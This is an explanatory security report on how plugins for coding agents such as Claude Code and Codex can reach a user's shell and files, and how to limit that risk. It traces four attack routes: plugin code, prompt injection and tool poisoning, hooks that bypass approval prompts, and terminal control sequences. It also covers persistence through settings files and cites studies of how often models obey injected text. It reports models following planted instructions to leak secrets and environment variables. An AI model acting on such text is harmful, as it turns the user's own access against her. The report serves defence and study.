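# Coding agents that trust their plugins' output: the risk to the local machine and how to limit it

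## Coding agents, plugins and the trust boundary between them

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a task that its user describes in ordinary words. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They accept plugins, which are third-party extensions that connect the agent to an outside service, such as an issue tracker or a database, or add written instructions for a kind of work. Plugins save effort but create an unusual security problem. The agent can do nearly anything its user can do from the command line. A plugin can run its own code on the same machine, and it can also add text to the input of the model that chooses the agent's next action.

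### How the agent loop works

The model itself only produces text. Whatever happens on the machine happens through the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describes as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* draws the same line: Claude is the model, and Claude Code is the layer around it. Model and harness take turns in a loop:

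1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before its next step. In Claude Code this includes the system instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of files the agent has opened, the output of earlier commands and any skills in use.
2. The model responds, either with plain text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments (read this file, run this shell command). Nothing has happened on the machine yet.
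3. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, the settings that allow a call, deny it or put it to the user. It then runs the call, or sends the model a rejection message in place of a result.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model produces a response with no tool call in it.

In an example from Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the model takes four turns to fix the failing tests in one file. It first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file. Next it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. Finally, it reports the fix in plain text. The user typed only one sentence, and each step after the first test run depended on what the tools had returned.

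Text also stays in the context between turns. A sentence that arrived in a tool result on turn two is still there on turn thirty, unless the harness has since summarized the older conversation.

The permission mode determines how much of step 3 a person sees. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness prompts the user before editing files or running shell commands that could change the system. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate model) reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283 on; earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans. So on a current installation with default settings, no person reads most tool calls before they run.

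Other products work in much the same way. According to a literature review by Maloyan and Namiot (2026), *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, modern coding agents share a common design that combines a language model, a runtime that executes tool calls, a registry of skills and plugins, and a connection to the file system, shell and web.

### What a plugin contains

Anthropic's *Plugins overview* defines a Claude Code plugin as a directory of components that the harness installs and loads as one unit. Some components run as code on the machine, some enter the context as text, and most can do both.

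| Part | What it is | Runs as code? | Enters the context as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | A program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools | Yes, as a local process or on a remote machine | Yes: tool names and descriptions, the server's own instructions, and every result |
| Hook | A command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as session start | Yes | It can: some hooks add text to the context |
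| Skill | A file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts | It can: the harness runs commands embedded in the file | Yes |
| Command | A prompt that the user invokes by name | It can, in the same way as a skill | Yes |
| Script | A Python or shell file that the other parts call | Yes | Only through its output, when the caller passes that on |

A plugin's code can start early in a session, with little action from the user. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* (July 2026) lists thirty events that can trigger a hook, including the start of a session and the moments before and after a tool call. MCP servers start automatically once the user enables the plugin. A plugin can also include monitors, an experimental feature. These are shell commands that run in the background for the whole session, outside any sandbox, and the harness passes each line they print to the model as a notification.

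The name and description of every skill that the model may invoke by itself are in the context on every turn, even in sessions where nobody uses the plugin. The skill's full text loads only when the skill is used.

A skill can contain shell commands as well as text for the model. One sample skill from Anthropic, which summarises uncommitted changes, contains a line with a version-control command. The harness runs that command and replaces the line with its output before the model sees the file, so the model cannot judge the command first. The same is true of plugin commands, which Anthropic has merged into skills. Hooks are shell commands, but they can also supply text to the model. Anthropic lists adding context at session start as one of their uses.

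The parts also call each other. Red Hat pointed out in guidance from August 2026 that a skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user agreed to the install but not separately to any of these steps.

### Whose access the plugin has

In a hypothetical example, a developer works in one project folder on her laptop and runs a coding agent from the terminal. She has installed an issue-tracker plugin, whose MCP server runs as a local process, accepts a ticket number and returns the ticket's text. The laptop also holds an SSH key that she uses to push code to her company's repositories, and a credential file for the company's cloud account. She asks the agent to fix the bug described in a ticket. The fix requires neither the key nor the credential file.

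Both are within reach all the same, because of the way desktop operating systems decide who may open a file. They go mainly by user account and not by program. When the developer starts the agent, it runs under her account. When the agent in turn starts a shell command or a plugin's server, the new process normally gets the same account and a copy of the same environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens. The file permissions on her SSH key shut out other accounts, but they do nothing against a program that she herself has started; her SSH client has to read the key in exactly that way. (A passphrase puts a second lock on the key. A plain-text credential file has no second lock.)

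Claude Code can run any command the user can. Anthropic writes of plugins that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* states that hooks also execute locally with the user's permissions.

The permission check in the agent loop applies only to the model's tool calls. In manual mode, but not in auto mode, the harness prompts the developer before the model's file-reading tools open something outside the project folder. The issue-tracker server, however, is already a running process. If its code opens the credential file, it does so without a tool call, so the harness has nothing to check. Only a limit outside the harness, such as an operating-system sandbox around that process, would stop the read.

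A remote MCP server, by contrast, runs on someone else's machine, so it cannot open the developer's files directly. It can only send text, so any harm it does to the laptop has to pass through the agent.

Under the principle of least privilege, each component should have only the access its task requires. The issue-tracker plugin needs a network connection to the tracker and a token that can read tickets. On the developer's laptop, it also has access to the source code, the SSH key and the cloud credentials, which it does not need.

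### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Text can do damage even when there is no hostile code on the laptop. Prompt injection happens when a model follows instructions in text it received as data. On its security page for Claude Code, Anthropic describes it as an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text comes from a web page, a document or a tool result rather than from the user.

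Databases once had a similar weakness, which programs can avoid by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as part of the query. A language model has no separate channel for input. The harness joins the system instructions, the developer's request and the ticket text into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. Markers show where a tool result begins and ends, but they are tokens too, and the model follows them only because of its training, since no parser enforces them. Developers can also train models to rank system instructions above the user's and the user's above tool output, which Maloyan and Namiot conclude reduces attacks without eliminating them. Anthropic also acknowledges that no system is completely immune.

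Even with better markers, a useful agent must take some direction from data. If the ticket says the invoice total should include tax, the agent should change the code. If the project's README gives the command for running the tests, the agent should run it. A hostile sentence can have the same grammar. It is hostile because the developer would not want the agent to carry it out, and the text itself doesn't contain that information.

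Security researchers have long called the resulting failure the confused deputy problem. Someone gets a program to do something that the program has permission to do but they don't. Suppose a compiler can write to a company's billing file, but ordinary users can't. A user runs the compiler and names the billing file as the destination for its output. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission to write there, and the output overwrites the billing records.

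The coding agent is a deputy of this kind, with far broader authority than a compiler. It runs with all of the developer's permissions, even when it is reading a ticket written by someone who has no account on her laptop. If the ticket text leads the model to request the cloud credential file and send its contents elsewhere, the operating system has no basis for blocking it, because the developer's account is reading her own file.

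### Trust boundaries and implicit trust

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that should not have the same authority. Maloyan and Namiot name four for coding agents: between user and agent, agent and tool, one tool and another, and one session and the next. Plugins strain the boundary between agent and tool most. At that boundary, they say, the agent should treat a tool's response as untrusted data and never as executable instructions.

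They also report that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one of the four boundaries adequately. However, they ran no replication experiments of their own, and other counts in the paper are inconsistent (42 attack techniques in the abstract, 31 in the introduction). The architecture alone makes it plausible that failures are common, but the exact percentage should carry little weight.

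An agent trusts a plugin implicitly when it acts on the plugin's output without checking the output's origin, form or consequences. On the developer's laptop, an origin check would record that an outside reporter wrote the ticket, rather than the developer. A form check would test whether the response looks like a ticket, for instance with a number, a title and a body below some maximum length. A consequence check would examine the action the model proposes after reading the ticket, and block a command that opens the SSH key during a bug fix.

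Current agents have some such checks. Manual approval and the auto-mode classifier both check consequences, and Claude Code asks the user to confirm a new MCP server before first use in an interactive session. But that confirmation covers the server, not each output it later returns. A listing in Anthropic's directory does not show that a server's output is safe either, because Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria but states that it does not security-audit any MCP server.

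### Malicious, compromised and merely honest plugins

A malicious plugin is built by its author to do harm. On the hypothetical laptop, the issue-tracker server would return real tickets while secretly copying the credential file. The attacker only needs to publish the plugin and get someone to install it. Reading the code carefully before installation has a fair chance of exposing the malicious behavior, provided the code runs locally and the reader can see all of it.

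A plugin written in good faith can be compromised if someone else gains control of what users receive, perhaps by taking over a maintainer's account or the server that answers the plugin's requests. Red Hat describes installation as a decision to trust the developer's entire release pipeline, because one malicious commit on the branch that users install from reaches everyone who installs afterwards. A remote MCP server is worse in this respect, since its operator or an intruder can change what it returns without a commit. A review protects against such changes only if the reviewed version is still the one that runs.

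In the remaining case, a plugin with no malicious code relays hostile text. For example, an issue tracker accepts tickets from customers, one of them writes a ticket aimed at the agent, and the plugin returns it unchanged. This attack requires only the lowest of Maloyan and Namiot's attacker levels, which covers people who can merely place content where an agent will read it. Publishing a plugin requires the next level up. Reading the plugin's source will not reveal the attack, because the hostile text is in the ticket.

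Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, is one example. According to Red Hat, the security firm Pluto Security found that Hookify read rule files from the project directory and passed their contents to the model through the hook-output channel, which the agent trusted. Anyone who could plant a file in a repository could therefore steer the agent of a Hookify user who opened that repository. The researchers tried five texts that resembled ordinary project conventions on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. All five led the model to leak environment variables and local secrets, and it flagged none of them as an injection. Five trials on one model are too few to estimate how often such attacks would succeed, but they show that the attack was possible.

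Anthropic closed the report as intended behaviour. In its view, the trust boundary is the dialog in which the user agrees to trust a directory, and agreeing also covers the instructions inside it. This is partly reasonable, because project files often contain legitimate instructions for agents, but it requires the user to vouch for files she has probably not read. It also doesn't protect the developer with the issue tracker, because the hostile text comes from a customer she doesn't know and arrives after she has answered the dialog, through a server she has already approved.

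## Tracing the routes from a plugin to the shell and files

A plugin can reach the shell and the user's files by four routes. Its own code can run commands and open files directly. The text it returns can lead the model to do the same. Its hooks and settings can change what the harness permits. Text it sends to the terminal can mislead the person who approves the agent's actions. One installation may contain all four routes, so an assessor should map the whole installation before judging any single plugin.

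### Mapping an installation

The map records where each component's code runs, where its output goes and what can happen there. It takes four steps.

1. List the components. In Claude Code, Anthropic names three places to look: the settings list the enabled plugins, the folder `~/.claude/plugins/` holds the downloaded files, and the running session holds whatever loaded at startup or at the last reload. A plugin's manifest is a poor guide to its contents. As Pluto Security points out in a guide to Claude's extensions, it can consist of a name, a description, a version and an author, with no statement of what the plugin can do. The assessor has to open the folders beside it to see which components are there.
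2. Mark where each component's code runs. It may run as a separate process on the laptop, inside the harness or on a remote machine. Plain text does not run at all. The answer can differ between products: a skill used through the Claude API runs in a container with no outbound network access, while in Claude Code the same file has the user's full file and network access.
3. Mark where the output goes, which may be the context, the harness, the terminal or a file on disk. Some outputs are easy to miss. A plugin can configure a language server, a program that analyses source code for errors, and by default Claude Code adds its findings to the context after edits.
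4. List what that destination can do. A model that reads hostile text can request any tool the harness offers. The harness can approve or alter a tool call. The terminal shows the user what she is about to approve, and a file on disk can change the behaviour of the next program that reads it.

Claude Code's read-only `/hooks` menu shows each hook's source and the full text of what it runs. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, which covers versions up to 2.1.309, hooks inside a skill file register only when the user or the model invokes the skill, and stay active for the rest of the session. Checking the menu at startup can therefore miss them.

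The map should also include the project folder, because a repository can bring its own MCP servers, hooks, skills and settings without anyone installing a plugin.

For the hypothetical issue-tracker plugin on the developer's laptop, the map is short:

| What the plugin supplies | Where it runs | Where its output goes | What can happen there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server program | On the laptop, under the developer's account | Disk, network and context | It can read the SSH key and the cloud credentials |
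| Tool description | Nowhere; it is text | Context | The model can request shell and file tools |
| Ticket text | Nowhere; it is text | Context, after a ticket lookup | The model can request shell and file tools |

### Route 1: the plugin's own code runs as the user

In the most direct route, the harness starts the plugin's MCP server, hook or monitor as an ordinary program, without involving the model. That program can open whatever the user's account can. The security of this route depends on what causes the harness to start the program and whether anyone reviews the program first.

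Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) describes tests of projects prepared for Codex and Claude Code. After the researchers accepted each agent's request to trust the folder, code from the project ran in both agents before anyone typed a prompt. It needed no response from the model and no approval of a shell command.

Codex already guarded against the most obvious version of this attack. Since version 0.129.0, it has computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of each command hook's definition, and it skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. (Hooks from an organisation's managed configuration are exempt.) But a project can also define a local MCP server, which is another program that Codex starts on the user's machine. Codex started the server when the project opened, even though nothing had called it, and had no similar review for MCP servers.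 The hook review is also limited because the hash covers the definition but not the contents of any script it names.

Claude Code has no equivalent hook review, so Datadog Security Labs looked for a less conspicuous setting. A project's settings can supply environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits when it starts. Claude Code also runs the version-control program Git automatically at startup to gather repository information. The researchers' project changed the environment so that Claude Code ran a program from the repository instead of the real Git. The missing control was a review of project-supplied environment values before any process inherited them. Starting Git from a fixed location would have prevented this attack, but similar attacks would still be possible because other programs also take instructions from the environment. For the same reason, Datadog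 considers any list of forbidden variables incomplete.

In both tests, the hostile files came with a project, not an installed plugin. The findings still apply to plugins, because a plugin's MCP servers also start automatically once the user enables the plugin, and they run under the same account.

Check Point Research found that hooks in a repository could run code in older versions of Claude Code before the user had answered the trust dialog. Pluto Security dates one fix to version 1.0.111, which stopped project settings and server definitions from triggering code before the dialog appeared. Version 2.0.65 fixed another flaw, in which a project setting could redirect the agent's network traffic and expose the user's API key before the user could decline. Both fixes delay the risky action until after the dialog, so they do not protect a user who accepts it.

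Claude Code shows no trust dialog when a script or build server runs it in non-interactive mode. According to Anthropic, the harness then treats the folder as trusted and runs any hooks committed to the repository. An assessor should map these automated runs separately from the developer's own sessions.

A plugin with an honest author can also do harm if its code has a flaw. Pluto Security examined mcp-atlassian, a server for the issue tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence. The server has been downloaded more than four million times, and in one mode it accepted connections from the whole local network without authentication. Together with two other flaws, this let an attacker on the same network run code on the machine running the server. The attacker connected to the server directly, so defences inside the model or the agent's permission system would not have applied.

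On the developer's laptop, a malicious issue-tracker server would go through four steps, each with its own check:

1. The developer enables the plugin. Reading the source and fixing the reviewed version could stop the attack here.
2. The harness starts the server. A review of the exact program it is about to start could stop it, provided that the review also covers the files the program loads.
3. The server opens the cloud credential file. An operating-system sandbox that gives the server access only to its own folder would refuse.
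4. The server sends the file's contents to the attacker. A network limit that allows only the tracker's address would block this, unless the attacker can also collect the data through the tracker.

The agent's permission rules don't appear in this list, because the server opens the file without a tool call.

### Route 2: text in the context leads the model to act

The issue-tracker server may instead be harmless, while a customer's ticket contains malicious instructions. If the model follows them by requesting the built-in shell or file tools, the agent becomes a confused deputy.

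Most installations have this route. In telemetry from Pluto Security's corporate customers, published in 2026, 82% of MCP installations were on servers that normally bring in other people's text, such as search results, email, tickets or logs. That figure measures exposure and doesn't measure how much of the text is hostile. Pluto's customers may also differ from other companies.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working proof of concept on recent models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompt injection led to unauthorized code execution through Claude Code and Codex while they were searching for vulnerabilities. Whether this route exists is a separate question from how often models comply with injected instructions.

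A malicious author can also put instructions in a tool's description, which the harness gives the model to help it decide when to call the tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The attacker needs control of the server, or of the description it provides, but doesn't have to wait for the agent to look up a particular ticket.

A plugin's author can also show a harmless description when the user approves the server and replace it later, a tactic known as a rug pull. This works because nothing compares the current description with the approved one. Pluto Security recommends storing a hash of the approved text and reviewing any change before the model sees it.

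A tool's description can affect how the model uses other plugins' tools. Suppose the developer has also installed a messaging plugin from a reputable company. Text in the issue tracker's description might lead the model to put private data into a message, even though the tracker has no access to the messaging plugin's code or credentials. Researchers call this cross-server shadowing. On the map, the line from a tool description therefore leads to every tool in the session, not only the plugin's own.

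According to Pluto Security, the security firm LayerX showed how such a combination works in Anthropic's desktop application in 2026 by placing an instruction in a calendar event. When the user vaguely asked the agent to deal with the event, it used a calendar connector and then a second extension that could run commands on the computer. The attack needed both extensions, but a coding agent already has a shell, so one plugin that returns hostile text can be enough.

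The ticket attack on the developer's laptop also takes four steps:

1. A customer writes a ticket containing an instruction for the agent. The plugin could return only tickets from employees, which would stop the attack but make the plugin less useful. Labelling the ticket as outside text helps later checks, though a label does not by itself prevent the model from following the text.
2. The server returns the ticket and the harness adds it to the context. A form check can reject an oversized response or an unexpected field. It will pass a short hostile sentence in an otherwise normal ticket.
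3. The model requests the cloud credential file. A permission rule that denies access to that file would stop the request, whatever the model had read. The rule has to cover shell commands as well as the file-reading tool, since either can open the file.
4. The model requests a command that sends the contents elsewhere. A prompt or the auto-mode classifier may catch the command. A sandbox with a network limit would block the connection even if both missed it.

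The checks at steps 3 and 4 are more dependable than the earlier ones because they don't have to recognise a hostile sentence. Fixing a tax calculation does not require cloud credentials, whether the request for them came from a malicious ticket or from a mistake by the model.

### Route 3: the harness accepts hook output or settings as authoritative

A hook can take part in the harness's decision to allow or refuse a tool call. Anthropic documents that a hook can allow a call, change its arguments before it runs, or replace the result that the model receives. Another kind of hook can answer a permission request on the user's behalf and add rules so that the harness does not prompt the user again.

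A company might use a hook to block a dangerous command, or to remove passwords from a result before the model reads it. But a malicious plugin can use a hook to remove the prompt the user was relying on. If the issue-tracker plugin included a hook, it could approve a command that the developer expected to review herself.

Crosley notes in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook's approval cannot override a deny rule in the settings. A rule that forbids access to the credential file would still apply, while a rule that only asks the user would offer less protection.

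Settings can widen access in less obvious ways. In Claude Code, the list of allowed tools in a skill file approves those tools in advance but does not forbid others, according to Pluto Security. Plugins can also include subagents, which are helper agents with their own instructions, but Anthropic does not let those subagents define hooks, MCP servers or a permission mode.

A hook can also add text to the context without displaying it as a chat message. The Hookify attack, which Anthropic regards as intended behaviour, used this method to pass a planted rule file to the model through what Pluto Security calls a trusted system-message channel. The model leaked environment variables and read `.env.local`, a file where developers often store passwords and keys for local use.

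Nothing checked where the text in Hookify's output came from. The plugin's code was not malicious, but its output included text from whoever had written the rule file, and the harness gave that text the same trust as the plugin the developer had installed. An assessor mapping a hook should therefore also record which files the hook reads and who can write to them.

"Trusted channel" is Pluto's description. According to Anthropic's current documentation, `systemMessage` normally holds a warning for the user, and a separate field carries text to the model. For hooks that run in the background, the harness delivers both to the model. Pluto didn't report testing the same instructions in an ordinary tool result, so its tests don't show how much the channel contributed to the model's compliance.

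An attacker can also combine a hook's authority with hostile text. Red Hat cites a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a malicious hook bypassed the Claude Code approval prompt that would have interrupted an indirect prompt injection. The injection then led to the theft of the user's files.

### Route 4: terminal text changes what the user sees

A terminal prints most characters but treats certain sequences as commands. These control sequences can move the cursor, erase a line, change a colour, create a link or write to the clipboard. Build tools use them for harmless purposes such as progress bars. If a harness prints a plugin's output unchanged, control sequences in that output can alter text already on the screen.

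The risk is greatest when the user is approving an action. Suppose the harness displays a shell command that includes text from a ticket and waits for approval. Control sequences in the text could hide part of the command or draw something harmless over it. If the user approves, the harness runs the full command, including the part she never saw. This happens because the harness lacks a filter to remove control characters, or make them visible, before it displays the text.

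Claude Code applies such a filter to hooks. On macOS and Linux, hooks run without direct access to the terminal. They can have Claude Code emit a sequence for them, but only to set a window title, show a notification or ring the bell. Anthropic says that Claude Code ignores the whole request if it contains anything else, including cursor movement, colours, links or clipboard writes.

This protection covers hooks, but an assessor still has to check how the harness displays tool results and approval prompts. The harness's filters can't protect a developer who prints a plugin's log file in a separate terminal window, because that output doesn't pass through the harness.

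Neither Datadog's startup tests nor the Hookify tests used control characters. The argument for this mechanism is based on how terminals work, and each agent needs to be tested before anyone assumes it is vulnerable.

Plugins can also change what the user sees through a documented feature. One type of hook replaces the agent's message on screen, while the transcript and the model's context keep the original. According to the documentation, this hook changes the agent's messages, not the approval prompt, but a false explanation above a genuine command could still persuade the user to approve the command.

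According to dsebastien's personal notes, plugins have also been able to include mods since October 2026. Mods are functions that run inside Claude Code, and Anthropic says they can draw in the interface. Pluto Security tested mods and reported four trust gaps, including silent access to secrets and spoofing of the interface. An assessor should therefore enter a mod on the map twice, once as code that runs on the machine and once as something that can change the display.

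### How one written file affects later sessions

An attack can outlast its session if it changes a file that the agent loads again. For example, it can add a session-start hook to a settings file. The harness then runs the hook's command whenever the user starts a new session or resumes an old one, without the model having to read the hostile text again.

Criminals have already used this method. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious packages from npm, the JavaScript package registry, that installed session-start hooks for Claude Code. The hooks ran every time someone reopened an affected project.

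How far the change spreads depends on where the file is. A hook in the user's own settings applies to all her projects. A hook in a project's settings applies to that project, and if she commits the file, it also reaches colleagues who download the repository. Skills and project instruction files can persist in the same way, but they contain text for the model, so they take effect only if the model follows that text again.

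The change may also take effect before the next session, because Claude Code watches its settings files and normally picks up edits to hooks while it is running. A session-start hook can also write to an environment file, which Claude Code runs as shell code before each later Bash command in the session.

Anzenna, a security company, points out that the agent can write to these files itself. Hostile text can therefore lead the agent to install code that later runs without the model. In the issue-tracker example, the model would have to follow a malicious ticket only once, by adding a hook to the project's settings. Even if the developer then noticed something odd and uninstalled the plugin, the hook would still run at the next session, because it is in the project's settings, not the plugin's folder.

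The first check is to deny writes to settings, skill and instruction files, or at least to prompt the user about them. Claude Code can also run a user-defined hook when a configuration file changes, and that hook can block the change from taking effect. Codex would not run a new hook until the user had reviewed its definition.

These checks can miss a change to a script that an approved hook runs, because the hook's definition stays the same. To catch that, the developer has to compare the script with the version she reviewed.

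### The four routes compared

The table describes an interactive session after the user has installed the plugin and trusted the folder.

| Route | Is the model involved? | Does a prompt appear? | Class of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The plugin's own code runs as the user | No | Not for the files it opens or the connections it makes | Review and pinning before installation; a sandbox around the process |
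| 2. Text in the context leads the model to use its tools | Yes | Often in manual mode; in auto mode a classifier reviews most actions | Output validation, permission rules and a sandbox |
| 3. The harness accepts hook output or settings as authoritative | Only when the output is text for the model | Not for the hook's output, and a hook can answer a prompt for the user | Limits on which hooks and settings load; deny rules for sensitive files |
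| 4. Terminal text changes what the user sees | Not necessarily | Yes, but it may not match the action | Removal of control characters before display; a sandbox in case the user approves the wrong action |

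## Estimating how often an agent obeys a malicious plugin

The risk from a plugin depends on the chance that it delivers something hostile and the chance that the agent acts on it. If the plugin's own code steals files (route 1), only the first chance matters, because the model plays no part. If the attack relies on text that the model must act on (route 2), the risk is the product of the two chances. For example, if one ticket in 1,000 carried a hostile instruction and the model followed one such instruction in 50, one ticket lookup in 50,000 would lead to a harmful request.

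Security firms search marketplaces for malicious plugins, while academics and AI developers give models hostile text in tests and count how often the models comply. Models can comply often in these tests even if malicious plugins are rare in marketplaces.

### Malicious plugins in public marketplaces

The best-documented marketplace is ClawHub, where users of OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant, find and install skills. The security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills and reported that 341 were malicious (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of the 341 used a fake prerequisite to install a program that steals data from Macs. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, found far fewer malicious skills.

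| Audit of ClawHub | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 ("likely malicious") | 1.9% |

Other estimates are higher. Bitdefender Labs found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of those listed, which implies a catalogue of about 5,900. That is between Koi's two totals, but Koi's later scan covered a larger catalogue and found fewer malicious skills than *SkillGate* reports. Removals or a different definition of "malicious" could explain the gap.

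*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an audit by the security firm Snyk that found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of published skills. A flaw can be an honest mistake, so this figure isn't comparable to the counts of malicious skills.

The chance that a particular installation is malicious can differ from the share of listings that are malicious, even if that share is accurate. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers on ClawHub gave their skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated the skills' download counts and ratings. A user who searched for a well-known skill and took the top result may therefore have run a higher risk than that share suggests, while a user who followed a link from a vendor's own site probably ran a lower one. ClawHub was unusually easy to publish on, since it required only a skill file and an account more than a week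 old.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* also reports that investigators traced the 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Installing five skills from one publisher is therefore closer to taking a single risk than five independent ones.

For MCP servers the recorded share is much smaller. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in mid-2025. They ran a scanner on servers from four of the registries, which together listed 52,539 servers. It flagged 18 for suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions and 833 for exploitable flaws in their code. If the scanner covered every server in those four registries, the 18 amount to about one in 2,900. But it looked for misleading descriptions and coding flaws, so it could have missed a server with an ordinary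 description and code written to steal files.

Some reports have no denominator. Datadog Security Labs, for example, cites the three npm packages that installed session-start hooks but doesn't say how many packages anyone examined to find them.

### Hostile text that reaches an honest plugin

If the plugin is honest, the chance that its output is hostile depends on who wrote the text it relays. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) measured this on GitHub. The study examined about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but includes in the raw version an agent receives.

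The study found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI agents. About two-thirds came from projects that were coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one for every 3.3 million items examined. The true rate of hostile text is probably higher, since the study didn't count instructions written in plain view.

An agent that reads 100 tickets on each of 250 working days reads 25,000 a year. At GitHub's average rate, there is about a 0.8% chance that at least one of them contains a hidden attack.

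That average can be misleading for a project that someone has a reason to attack. Six large vendors' repositories received 44% of the attacks. One attack in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so its author had evidently read the project's workflow first. Attacks also stay online for a long time. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and intact, some in issues that the maintainers had closed.

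### Tests with poisoned tool descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) is the largest test of tool poisoning. It uses 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and has 1,348 test cases, although its counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497. Each case added a tool with a malicious description to the model's input, followed by a harmless request from a user. The poisoned tool never ran, and the attack succeeded if the model requested a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action, such as reading a private key.

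Wang and colleagues count 20 agents, but their results table lists 16 distinct models, four of them twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. They report an average attack success rate of 36.5%, while the 20 averages in the table have a mean of 37.0%. Neither figure represents a typical model well, because success ranged from 5.1% for one Qwen model without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, and Qwen models account for eight of the 20 settings.

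Some more capable models did worse. Turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate against the smallest Qwen model from 14.0% to 41.8%. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases, and the attack succeeded against it 34.3% of the time.

Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in this test. The test also used a bare MCP pipeline rather than a commercial host (the application that contains the harness), so no product's permission rules or classifier could intervene. The 36.5% is evidence that 2025 models often trusted tool descriptions, but it is not an estimate for a current installation of Claude Code or Codex.

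Li and Gao did use commercial hosts. They paired Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude Desktop supported only the Claude model. They tried attacks through a tool's description and, separately, through an error message that the tool returned. Some attacks were meant to make the model call one of the host's built-in tools, such as its file reader, and others to make it call a tool provided by an MCP server. They ran each combination five times, and the table shows how many attacks succeeded.

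| Host and model | Description, built-in tool | Description, server tool | Error message, built-in tool | Error message, server tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Windsurf, GPT-4o | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Windsurf, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Windsurf, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
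| Claude Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cline, GPT-4o | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Cline, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Li and Gao conclude that attacks on built-in tools succeed consistently more often than attacks on server tools. In total, 42 of 50 attacks through descriptions succeeded on built-in tools, compared with 30 of 50 on server tools. For attacks through error messages, the counts were 48 and 37. However, several individual comparisons were tied, and description attacks on Windsurf with GPT-4o succeeded more often on server tools. The general pattern is bad for users of coding agents, because the shell and file tools are built in.

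A third kind of attack, meant to extract the system prompt, tool list and conversation history, succeeded in every run with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning displayed by the hosts showed that Gemini sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal and followed them anyway.

Five runs are enough to show that an attack can work, but too few to measure how often it does. An attack that succeeds 55% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time. Li and Gao say that they repeated the runs to establish feasibility, not to make a broader statistical claim.

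### Tests with hostile results, and with newer models

*A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to optimise the descriptions and results of malicious MCP tools, then tested the tools on coding agents. The attacks fully achieved their aim in an average of 74.4% of tasks against GLM-4.6, the model used in the search, and 24.5% against four other models without further optimisation.

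GPT-5, one of those four, called the malicious tool in 65% to 76% of tasks, depending on the attacker's goal. Yet none of the attacks that aimed to steal data or tamper with files succeeded against it, and only 22% of those that aimed to derail its reasoning did. A model is evidently much more likely to call a malicious tool than to do what the tool's author wants.

Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real GitHub attacks against more recent models. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attack targeted, with simulated shell, file, label and comment tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, carried out eight (19%), one of them only partly. In some of those eight cases, it requested commands that would have printed environment variables or sent data to the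 attacker.

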